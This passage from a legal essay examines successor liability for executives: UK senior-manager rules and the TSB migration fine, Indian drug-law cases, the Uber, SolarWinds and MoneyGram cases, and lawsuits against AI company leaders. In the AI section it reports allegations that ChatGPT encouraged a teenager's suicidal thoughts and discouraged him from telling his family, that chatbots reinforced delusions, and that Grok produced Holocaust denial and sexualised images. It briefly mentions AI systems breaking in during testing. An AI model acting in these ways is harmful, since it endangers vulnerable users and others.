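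Under Parliament's wording, a British senior manager has the duty because she holds the post. This avoids the difficulty, seen in the leather spray case, of explaining how a newcomer acquires a predecessor's duty.

### Records of who was responsible

In a large bank, it can be hard to show who was responsible for an activity on a given date, so the regime relies on two documents. A statement of responsibilities sets out what one senior manager is in charge of, and a management responsibilities map shows how the firm divides the work among all its senior managers.

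Neither document is conclusive. Under the FCA's guidance on penalties, *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, the regulator will also look at how the firm worked in practice, using minutes, emails, phone recordings and organisation charts. A newcomer who starts running a department before anyone updates the paperwork could therefore already be responsible for it. She could also show that a task listed under her name had stayed with a colleague.

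Under the guidance, the regulator considers whether a departing manager, and the manager above them, took reasonable steps to ensure an orderly transition. For the new manager, it considers whether there was a proper handover at all. The obvious way to prove one is a written note listing open problems, unfinished repairs and recent contact with the regulator. The note protects the departing manager, but it also establishes when the successor learned of each problem.

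A new manager may also find that her bank is already negotiating a settlement. Banks have reasons, such as a discount on the fine, to admit breaches that a manager would prefer to contest. Under the guidance, findings by a court, a tribunal or the FCA's own decision-making committee do not bind a manager who took no part in the proceedings, so she can still argue that the bank broke no rule.

### What the FCA expects of a newcomer

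The FCA compares a manager with a competent person in the same position, with the same responsibilities and in the same circumstances at the time. The FCA must prove that the manager fell short. A newcomer is therefore better off than under the strict reading of Park.

Two of the 18 considerations in the guidance are mainly about new managers. One is how long the manager had been in the role, and the other is whether she took reasonable steps, when she took up each responsibility, to assess how that area was run and its risks controlled. Where appropriate, she should check what people tell her against other evidence and challenge it, and she should deal promptly with any problems she finds. The new lawyer at General Motors who asked about the Cobalt and accepted the answer would have done only part of this.

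The guidance does not set a number of days or weeks. It also takes account of what a manager should have known about regulators' concerns, so an FCA letter in her predecessor's files would shorten the time she could reasonably take. A poor handover helps her case, but less as the months pass, because a competent manager would notice that basic information was missing and ask for it.

A tribunal ruling under the older rules was fairly generous to a new chief executive, John Pottage of the Swiss bank UBS. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, had accused him of doing too little about weaknesses in the business he had taken over. A document from Citibank quotes the tribunal's conclusion that he had taken "reasonable steps" by dealing with operational and compliance problems as they arose before July 2007. The regulator had not shown that his conduct fell below a reasonable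 standard. The current test is also based on reasonableness, so the ruling should still help a newcomer who starts by fixing immediate problems and only later finds that the whole system needs replacing, though it would not help someone who fixed nothing.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The PRA's fine on Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows in more detail what a regulator considers reasonable. Abarca had helped to plan the project that led to the fine before he joined the bank, so he had not inherited it from someone else.

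TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015, partly to move it onto Sabadell's own technology. Abarca was then Sabadell's chief process and information officer and ran its Spanish IT subsidiary. He began designing a migration proposal in July and joined TSB in October. TSB hired that subsidiary and a new British one, together known as SABIS, to build and run the new system.

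SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with whom TSB had no direct contracts. The services that moved to the new system early all ran into problems. In October 2017 TSB's board received a report warning that the bank still could not see all the risks in the services SABIS would provide. Abarca had played a leading part in TSB's decision to postpone the main migration from November 2017, but the bank did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

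On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable about its readiness, although some tests were unfinished. It had confirmations from three of its four most critical subcontractors and received the fourth on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations listed tasks or tests still to be done, but Abarca did not ask for updated ones. On 17 April he assured the board in writing that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers on the migration ran to 972 pages but did not include SABIS's letter.

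TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully. TSB could not practically go back to the Lloyds system.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. He had not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems, and he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter. The PRA did not find that he acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

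The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15 per cent of his income from TSB in the year before the breach ended. That income was £777,357, which made the fine £116,600, and a 30 per cent discount for settling reduced it to £81,620. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because the bank settled. The PRA published Abarca's fine on 13 April 2023, almost five years after the migration and more than three years after he gave up the post.

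The breach ran from 7 March 2016, when the regime came into force, to 22 April 2018. Abarca had joined TSB before the regime began, but the PRA did not apply the new rule to his earlier work. His responsibilities were unusually well documented. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration, and TSB's risk register named him as owner of the risk that it would disrupt the bank. At General Motors, by contrast, investigators had struggled to find anyone who had made a decision.

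Because the PRA relied on the conduct rule, the case did not test the words in section 66A about continuing breaches. But its reasoning suggests how a successor might have been treated. A new chief information officer who arrived on 9 April 2018 could not have been blamed for failing to reassess SABIS the previous autumn, and she would have had little chance of doing it properly in nine days. But she could have read a letter that admitted some tests were unfinished, and told the board that she had not verified it. If she had instead signed the same assurance as Abarca, she would have made a new mistake of her own, much as the heads of the leather spray subsidiaries did when they adopted the decision not to recall.

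### Penalties, recruitment and the 2026 reforms

Regulators have investigated many more people than Abarca. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The firm expected more fines within two years. However, an open investigation may end without a penalty, and the figure does not separate managers accused of causing a problem from those accused of failing to end an old one.

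There is little evidence about how the regime affects behaviour. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the finance ministry's response to a public consultation, supports keeping individual accountability but concludes that several of the legal requirements add paperwork without improving governance or conduct. It rests largely on the views of 58 respondents, many of them banks, insurers and their trade associations, which have an interest in lighter rules. It does not measure whether managers became more careful, and managers who stopped a breach early would seldom appear in any statistics.

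According to the response, several firms said the accountability rules deter candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. They also complained of slow approvals, delays in getting references and criminal records checks, and British rules that make bankers wait for part of their pay. It is therefore hard to tell how many candidates turned down jobs because they feared liability, and harder still to tell how many worried about a predecessor's mistakes.

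The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the regime. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that some changes took effect on 24 April 2026. A firm filling a senior post temporarily used to have 12 weeks to apply for approval and receive it. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can do the job until the regulator decides. Since the regulators aim to decide within two months, a stand-in could spend about five months in the post without approval.

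Section 66A defines a senior manager as someone with a regulator's approval, so its rule about continuing breaches, as worded, does not cover a newcomer who is standing in without approval. The regulators have closed most of this small gap by applying the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, including the one Abarca broke, to stand-ins.

Firms can also now take up to six months to notify regulators of changes to their statements of responsibilities and maps. If several changes occur in that time, they need only send the latest version. Someone who ran a department for four months might therefore never appear in the regulator's copy, which could make it harder to prove who was in charge on a particular day unless the firm keeps its own good records.

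Further changes need legislation. A Financial Services and Markets Bill reached the House of Lords on 19 May 2026 and completed its committee stage there by 9 July, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill concludes Lords committee stage* (2026). The government wants to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the Act and leave them to the regulators. Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, though those managers would have the same duties as other senior managers. The package does not change the four conditions in section 66A.

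In the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* on Parallel Parliament, Lord Sikka criticised the bill for weakening accountability and dismantling reforms made after the 2008 crash. His criticism seems most persuasive when applied to record-keeping. Less paperwork need not make managers less careful, but a law that depends on who held a post at a particular time needs reliable evidence of who that was.

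### India: in charge when the offence was committed

When a company commits an offence under India's Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940, such as making or selling substandard medicines, section 34(1) makes the company guilty, along with everyone who was in charge of its business and responsible to it for running that business "at the time the offence was committed". Unlike the British rule, this wording does not mention continuing breaches.

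In *State of Haryana v. Brij Lal Mittal and Ors* (Justice Mukherjee, 1998), India's Supreme Court held that being a director was not enough to make someone liable for a company's offence. The case involved three directors of a company whose salt-solution injections had failed official tests in 1990. The complaint said little about them except that they were directors. The court held that prosecutors had to allege that each was in charge of the business and responsible for it at the material time, and it upheld a decision to end the case against them. Someone who is not a director can meet both requirements. The court also quoted an earlier food case in which it had been willing to infer a manager's responsibility from the nature of his job, but not a director's.

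An accused person who was in charge can avoid conviction by proving either that the company committed the offence without their knowledge or that they exercised all due diligence to prevent it. A new managing director whose staff hid a bad test result could therefore avoid conviction in India by proving that she did not know about the offence, which the strict reading of Park would not allow. But she has the burden of proof, whereas in Britain the regulator would have to prove that she had acted unreasonably.

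Section 34(2) covers any director, manager, secretary or other officer if the prosecution proves that the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. In a 1981 ruling published by Indian Kanoon, the Supreme Court explained that the provision is for directors and officers who were not directly in charge, and that it does not allow a court to punish the same person twice for one offence.

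Justice Mehta (2025), in *Shailyamanyu Singh versus State of Maharashtra*, applied the provision to a non-executive director of an Indian company in the Procter & Gamble group. In May 2015 the company had started to recall and destroy a batch of Vicks pain relief gel that had not yet expired. In June 2016 an inspector found expired gel from the company in a warehouse, and prosecutors accused the director and the company of supplying an unlicensed business. The director had answered some of the inspector's questions as the company's legal officer. The Supreme Court ended the case against him because the complaint did not explain how he had consented to the offence or contributed to it through neglect. It let the case against the other accused continue.

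Section 34(2) does not expressly require a director to have held office when the offence took place. In principle, a director's neglect might lead to an offence after he left. Mehta cited earlier rulings that limit criminal liability to people who were in charge at the time of the offence, but that limit is hard to reconcile with a provision meant for directors who were not in charge. A new director's neglect, however, cannot have caused an offence that was complete before she arrived.

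Suppose a company makes a bad batch of tablets in March, appoints a managing director in June and sells the last of the batch in July. Because she was in charge during the July sales, she would need to prove that she did not know about the defect or had taken all due care. If the company had sold every tablet by May, section 34(1) would not make her guilty merely because patients were still taking them in July. A German court might still ask why she had not recalled them.

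### A director who had already resigned

In *Yashpal Chail v. State of Uttar Pradesh and Another* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the reverse situation, a director who had left. Chail was a director of Elmac Remedies and, from July 2006, its manufacturing chemist. He resigned as chemist in December 2008 and as a director from 1 June 2009. On 15 June 2010 an inspector took samples of Elmac's "Fena" tablets from a medical shop. A report the following year classed them as adulterated and spurious, and a court summoned Chail in 2013.

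The state pointed out that Elmac's manufacturing licence still named him and ran until July 2011. The Supreme Court gave more weight to the official form recording his resignation from the board, since nobody had produced evidence that he kept working for the company. The court ended the case against him.

The result may well be right, but the judgment gives no date for when Elmac made or sold the tablets. If the company made them in early 2009, Chail was still a director, though no longer the manufacturing chemist, and the court should have asked whether he was in charge of the business then. The judges compared the date of his resignation with the date of the raid, which is when the inspector found the tablets but not necessarily when anyone committed an offence.

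The same shortcut would be unfair to a new director. Someone who joined Elmac in January 2010 would have been on the board during the raid, even if the company had made and sold the tablets a year earlier. The ruling does not state that she would be liable, and section 34 suggests that she would not be. In 2026 the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh again confined prosecutions to people in charge at the relevant time, as Verdictum's *Amit Kumar Bansal Ors v Sanjeev Kumar Gupta* (2026) describes. The accused argued that their company had already nominated one person as responsible for its business. Such a nomination could also help a newcomer if it records the date she took over that responsibility.

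## Uber and SolarWinds: security officers and earlier breaches

A company's security officer does much the same job as an AI developer's safety officer. Both are specialists who manage a technical risk at a company that other people run, and they may inherit weaknesses they did not create. American authorities have brought two well-known cases against security officers, Joe Sullivan of the ride-hailing company Uber and Tim Brown of the software company SolarWinds. An earlier case concerned Thomas Haider, who ran compliance at the money transfer company MoneyGram. The dates that mattered in these cases depended on what each man had allegedly done or failed to do, because the laws involved, unlike the British and Indian ones, do not refer to when a person held a post.

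### An investigation that came with the job

In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's private data store in code that was publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used the key to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, began to investigate Uber's data security.

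Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer in April 2015. A month later the FTC sent the company a formal demand for details of its security programme and of any unauthorised access to users' personal information besides a 2014 breach, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The 2014 breach predated Sullivan's appointment, but the investigation was still open and became part of his work. He supervised Uber's answers, gave a presentation to FTC staff in March 2016 and testified under oath on 4 November 2016.

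Ten days after Sullivan testified, hackers emailed him to say that they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money to delete it. They had broken into Uber's private GitHub account that October, found more keys in the code, and taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The data was unencrypted, and encryption was one of the subjects Sullivan had testified about.

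Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". In December, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements, which Sullivan had helped to draft and which falsely stated that they had taken no data. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, and he kept approving statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, according to Judge McKeown's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025).

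In the autumn of 2017 Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who inherited the breach and the cover-up. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew from its provisional settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with more reporting duties.

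The secrecy may also have hurt people outside Uber. The two hackers later pleaded guilty to computer fraud conspiracy. Prosecutors said the pleas showed that the hackers had broken into another company, Lynda.com, after Sullivan helped cover up the attack on Uber.

### Convicted of concealment

In August 2020, prosecutors charged Sullivan with two felonies, obstructing the FTC's investigation and misprision of a felony. Misprision means knowing that someone has committed a serious federal crime and taking steps to conceal it. A jury convicted him of both charges in October 2022.

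Sullivan faced up to eight years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 15 months, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Other security chiefs should not expect the same leniency; Dark Reading's *Judge Spares Former Uber CISO Jail Time Over 2016 Data Breach Charges* reports that Orrick wanted Sullivan to tell them "you got a break". The case was probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), and it divided the profession.

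Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan with causing the 2014 breach, which happened before he arrived. They did not charge him with letting the second one happen either, although the hackers had exploited the same vulnerability and he had been in the job for about 18 months. Such a charge would have tested liability for inherited harm, because Uber's engineers were already leaving keys in their code when he joined, and the habit exposed millions more people while he was in charge of security. Under the British rule for senior bank managers, a regulator would have asked what he had done to stop it. Both of his crimes, however, required him to act deliberately, and the jury did not have to consider whether he had run a weak security programme.

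Sullivan appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which upheld his convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. He argued, among other things, that staying silent can obstruct an investigation only if the person has a duty to speak, and that the duty to inform the FTC belonged to Uber. The court did not decide whether Sullivan had a duty of his own, because Uber admitted that it had one, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty even if they have none. The court saw no realistic way the jury could have found that Sullivan withheld the information to impede the FTC without also finding that he had caused Uber to withhold it.

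He also pointed out that he had told Uber's chief executive about the breach. The court rejected that argument in a footnote, partly because it found no legal support for it. A safety officer can largely satisfy Delaware's duty of oversight by warning the chief executive and the board, but telling the chief executive does not excuse an officer who then helps to keep the same information from a regulator.

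On the misprision charge, Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown replied that, under the computer crime statute, access is authorised only if the person had permission at the time. If companies could change permission retroactively, they could criminalise work that honest researchers had done lawfully, and extortionists could demand immunity as part of the ransom.

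In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as its *Order List* (2026) records, so the convictions stand.

### Taking over from Sullivan

Suppose Sullivan had left in February 2017 and Uber had hired a successor. The successor would have inherited a breach, a payment and a set of false statements to the FTC, whose investigation was still open. She could not have been guilty of arranging the payment. But if she had read the emails and then approved the next statement that the data was encrypted, she would have been obstructing the FTC herself.

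The outcome is less certain if she had read the emails and done nothing. Prosecutors would have had to show that she wilfully caused Uber to stay silent, which is hard if other people were handling the FTC and she never spoke to them. Their case would be easier if she supervised the company's answers, as Sullivan did. McKeown left open whether a security chief has a personal duty to disclose, and that question therefore matters more to a successor than it did to Sullivan.

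A newcomer could also commit misprision, because the underlying crime is someone else's and has to be complete before anyone can conceal it. A security officer who joined years after a hack could in principle commit the offence by destroying records of the hack. She would have to know that the hack was a felony punishable by more than a year in prison. The court thought this knowledge was easy to infer for Sullivan, who had once helped prosecute a hacking case, but few safety officers have that background.

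Khosrowshahi's conduct is a better model for an incoming executive. He asked what had happened, received a false answer, kept investigating and disclosed the breach within months of taking over.

### SolarWinds and Tim Brown

SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it announced that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates, in a large cyberattack now known as SUNBURST. In October 2023 the SEC (2023) sued the company and Brown, its chief information security officer, for fraud and internal control failures.

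The SEC accused Brown of misleading investors about how weak the company's defences were, not of letting the hackers in. The most important evidence was a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which described strong passwords and careful limits on who could reach sensitive systems. According to the SEC, internal assessments had found serious weaknesses in both, and some of the warnings came from Brown. The SEC asked the court to make him pay penalties and give up any gains, and to ban him from serving as an officer or director, according to SecurityWeek. The company and Brown denied the accusations.

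On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the fraud claims over the security statement proceed against SolarWinds and Brown, because the SEC had described in enough detail how the statement differed from what people inside the company knew. He dismissed the claims about the company's press releases and blog posts, the risk warnings in its financial filings, and its first announcements of the attack. He also held that a statute requiring "internal accounting controls" concerns financial accounting and does not let the SEC police a company's cybersecurity in general.

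The last of those rulings is the most useful to security officers. If the SEC had won on it, a company with a weak password system could have violated securities law even if nobody had lied about the system, and the officer responsible might have faced a claim for helping to cause the violation. After the ruling, the claim against Brown was about what SolarWinds had told people.

No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. The parties told the judge on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the whole case and agreed not to bring it again. The SEC wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its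 CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not explain what may have changed. A future SEC could bring a similar case against someone else, and Engelmayer's ruling would not bind judges in other courts.

### Brown's title and his work

News reports usually called Brown the chief information security officer, but he did not hold that title for most, and perhaps all, of the period the lawsuit covers. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), which covers October 2018 to 12 January 2021, describes him as "then-Vice President of Security and Architecture". His lawyer said he had been a vice-president and later became chief information security officer, according to ITPro Today's *SEC Charges Against SolarWinds CISO Send Shockwaves Through Security Ranks*.

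Brown's promotion therefore did not start the relevant period. Private equity firms had taken SolarWinds off the stock market in 2016, and it had no public investors to mislead until it returned in October 2018. Within that period, the claims against him depended on his work, including his part in producing and circulating the security statement. Similarly, in Hansen, a plant manager who returned as a project engineer was liable for the environmental work he actually did. At an AI developer, the title of vice-president would not protect the person who writes the public safety claims, and someone promoted to head of safety would remain responsible for claims she wrote in a more junior post.

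The case gives little guidance on officers who take over from outside, but its logic suggests how they would be treated. A security chief who joined SolarWinds in February 2021 could not have misled people who bought shares in 2019. She could, however, face a fraud claim of her own if she compared the security descriptions the company was still using with its internal assessments, saw that the descriptions were false and sent them to customers or investors anyway. The SEC did not sue Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive in January 2021, after the attack was public, and had to deal with its consequences.

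A new security officer who inherits a misleading web page and weak passwords and access controls can take the page down the same day, but replacing the passwords and controls can take years. She therefore has a good excuse for not having fixed them for much longer than she has one for leaving the page up.

### Thomas Haider and the duty to act

Haider's case was different because the authorities accused him of doing too little. MoneyGram lets customers hand over cash at one outlet for someone else to collect at another, and telemarketing fraudsters used it to collect money from their victims. Haider was its chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008. He headed the department responsible for preventing money laundering and oversaw the fraud department, according to *FinCEN Gets Its Man*, a note from the credit union trade association NAFCU.

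In December 2014 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, fined him $1 million, and federal prosecutors sued to collect it. They argued that he had failed to ensure that MoneyGram had an effective anti-money-laundering programme and reported suspicious transactions on time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement*. FinCEN had never before sued an individual over a compliance role.

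Haider's lawyers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act, under which the claim was brought, makes only the company liable for a poor programme. Judge David Doty disagreed because, as Thomson Reuters explains, the Act also allows penalties against a company's directors, officers and employees. The ruling did not decide the facts, and Haider settled before trial in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He accepted responsibility for failing to close outlets that posed a high risk of fraud and for organising the programme so that some reports of fraud did not reach the staff who reported suspicious activity.

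He had worked at MoneyGram for 16 years when he resigned in 2008, but the claims concerned his time running compliance. His successor would have taken over a network that still included dubious outlets, and the duty to maintain an effective programme does not end when one officer leaves. On the government's theory, she too could have been liable if she had read the complaints about an outlet and left it open, but she would not have been liable for the money fraudsters collected there before she started.

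A safety officer whose main failing is leaving a dangerous model in use resembles Haider more than Sullivan or Brown. But Haider's liability depended on a statute that requires companies to run a particular kind of programme and lets the government fine individuals who wilfully break the rules. Without a comparable law for AI, a regulator could not simply apply the same theory to the safety officer.

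### Responsibility without authority

Bethencourt writes in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* that Haider had failed to overcome resistance from MoneyGram's sales division to disciplining and closing suspect outlets. Compliance and security officers often complain that the company puts them in charge of a risk while other people control the budget, the products and customer relationships. If the sales department wins the argument and something goes wrong, the officer may be the easiest person to blame.

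Security officers made a similar complaint about the SolarWinds lawsuit. Timothy Gallagher, chief security officer of the investigations firm Nardello & Co., told Bloomberg Law that the case made security chiefs accountable for company filings that did not have their names on them. Security chiefs have usually reported to a more senior executive, such as a vice-president of information technology. Mike Hamilton, a former security chief for the city of Seattle, expected them to seek coverage under their companies' directors and officers insurance.

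Regulators have replied that they pursue individuals only for serious personal failings. When FinCEN announced the settlement, its acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, said Haider had been offered several ways to deal with plainly illegal activity and had not taken the required action. He thought holding such a person accountable strengthened the profession. In October 2023, shortly before the SEC sued Brown, its then head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said in a speech that the agency would normally act against compliance staff only if they had joined in misconduct, misled regulators or failed wholesale to do their job. He said it would not second-guess reasonable judgements made in good faith.

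This is a good answer in Sullivan's case. He could have told Uber's lawyers the truth without a budget or anyone's permission, and he lied to a new chief executive who was trying to find out what had happened. If the SEC's account was right, the answer also applies to the surviving claim against Brown, because an officer who cannot fix a weak system can still refuse to describe it as strong.

It is less convincing for an officer who argued for the right course and was overruled. The phrase "failed wholesale" gives a regulator wide discretion, and a speech by one head of enforcement does not bind the next. Haider's settlement does not resolve the point either, because no court heard evidence on how much power he had over the sales division. Under the Park test he could at least have raised the powerlessness defence.

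Personal liability can also give a specialist some of the authority she lacks. A compliance officer who can say she will be fined if an outlet stays open has more leverage over a sales director than one who can only appeal to the company's reputation. This works only if the law protects her once she has argued for closing the outlet and been overruled. Otherwise she has a reason to turn down the job, or to spend her time writing memos for her own defence.

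The problem is often worse with inherited products, because it is easier to refuse approval for a new outlet or model than to close one that already has paying customers. The newcomer must ask colleagues to give up income they rely on, and the people who approved the product may outrank her. A fair judgement of her conduct would consider whether she could withdraw the product herself, whom she asked if she could not, and how quickly she went to the board after a refusal.

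## AI executives named in lawsuits and investigations

No court has yet decided whether an AI executive is personally liable for harm that began before they took the job. Families have sued executives over the deaths of chatbot users. Prosecutors in Paris are pursuing Elon Musk and a former chief executive of his social network X, and American authorities are looking into break-ins by AI systems during testing. But most of the executives named so far founded their companies, so they cannot argue that the harm began under a predecessor.

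### Sam Altman and the ChatGPT lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. In November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

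The claims against Altman concern his own alleged conduct. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and that he knowingly sped up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model at issue, while deliberately bypassing safety protocols. If the family can prove that he directed the wrongdoing, it will not need to rely on a failure to act. Altman co-founded OpenAI and was running it when GPT-4o came out, so he cannot say that he inherited the model.

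The Raines are also suing up to ten employees whose names they do not yet know. The complaint describes them as current or former executives, managers and engineers who helped cut short the safety testing before the May 2024 launch. Someone who joined OpenAI that summer does not fit this description. But the complaint also alleges that on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

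Suppose a safety officer had joined in January 2025. She would have had no part in the launch, or in an instruction from the launch month that allegedly told ChatGPT to keep talking to users about self-harm. If she approved the February change, the family could sue her for her own decision. If she only left the older instruction in place, they would have to show that she knew or should have known of the danger and had enough control to deal with it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline. Such records could help prove what she should have known, though probably only if someone reviewed them or she was responsible for making sure someone did.

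On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a single judge should handle *Raine* together with 11 similar suits (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI and Altman supported the request for a single judge, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until that judge was appointed, including any further argument about whether the complaints were legally adequate. Courts normally use that argument to consider for the first time whether a claim against an individual executive can go ahead.

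Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate later sued in federal court. The federal defendants include Altman and certain employees and investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). They argued that the federal suit duplicated the state suit. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026 because the claims differed enough for both suits to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether Altman could be personally liable.

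Michael Lines, a Californian who says that using ChatGPT nearly killed him, has also sued Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) notes that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, allegedly over safety, and reinstated him five days later. Directors who joined later would have known that his leadership had been disputed. But Lines named only Altman and the OpenAI companies, as did the seven sets of claimants who asked Murphy to combine the cases. They would gain little by adding a recent director who had no part in the launch, since the company is better able to pay.

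### The founders of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had already left Character Technologies, the company they founded, when Megan Garcia sued them in October 2024 over her son's death. They had been engineers at Google, which refused in 2021 to release a chatbot they had developed, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left Google that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. Google rehired both founders that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal with the company.

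She alleged that the founders had personally written and designed much of the underlying model and had directed the company's employees. She also accused them of setting up the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returning to Google and leaving "a shell of a company" behind. Their departure was no defence to the first allegation, because they had been in charge throughout the period when Sewell used the app.

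The founders argued that a court in Florida had no power over them. Garcia conceded that their own links with the state were not enough. But she argued that they had controlled the company so completely that it had no real independence, and had misused it in a way that harmed her, so the court's power over the company extended to them. The judge thought Garcia's allegations might conceivably support this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), dated 21 May. The judge rejected the founders' motion for the time being, but let them file it again after 90 days so that Garcia could first gather evidence.

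The order stopped short of finding that the founders' personal involvement in the product brought them under the court's authority, although Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, described it that way. Shazeer renewed his motion, which Garcia's lawyers were still opposing in September 2025, according to a note in her testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025). The case settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to the software company SoftwareSeni. The settlement left no final ruling on whether the founders had to stand trial in Florida or whether they were liable.

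Garcia's argument about control fits founders who own much of their company. It would rarely work against a salaried safety officer with a few shares, so a claimant might have to sue where the officer lives or show that the officer had personal links to the claimant's state. The Raines did not face this problem because Altman lives in California.

The same order let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires that the defendant actually knew of the wrong, not just that it should have known, and that it substantially helped commit it. Google's employees had studied the dangers of Google's own chatbot model, and the judge thought one could infer from this that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A similar claim against a newly appointed individual could cover only the period after she learned of the defect, which is more favorable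 to her than a negligence claim would be.

The people who took over from the founders in August 2024 could not have prevented Sewell's death, and Garcia did not sue them. Their legal position would be weaker if another child were harmed in 2025 and the app still had the features Garcia complained about. By November 2025, Garcia's lawyers had taken on five other families suing the company, its founders and Google, according to the lawyers' filing in the ChatGPT cases.

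### Musk, Yaccarino and the Paris investigation of X

The French investigation raises the reverse question of whether executives are liable for harm that occurs after they leave, because one of them left before some of the alleged harm occurred. It began in January 2025 after a member of parliament and a senior official reported that X might have manipulated its algorithm to interfere in French politics. In July the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) gave the inquiry to the gendarmerie, a national police force, and extended it to individuals as well as the company.

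Prosecutors later added complaints about Grok, the chatbot built into X. In November 2025, Grok produced French-language posts questioning whether Auschwitz had gas chambers for killing people. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In late December and early January, Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of women and children at users' request, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*.

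On 3 February 2026, police searched X's Paris offices and prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews. The Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), said they were summoned as the de facto and legal managers of X "au moment des faits" (at the time of the events). According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk in Paris prosecutor's office on 20 April*, Yaccarino was the legal manager and Musk was the de facto manager, meaning someone who runs a company whatever their formal post.

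Yaccarino was chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025 (Fortune, 2026). She was in office when the complaints about the algorithm arrived, but she left about four months before Grok produced the posts about Auschwitz and about five months before the flood of images began.

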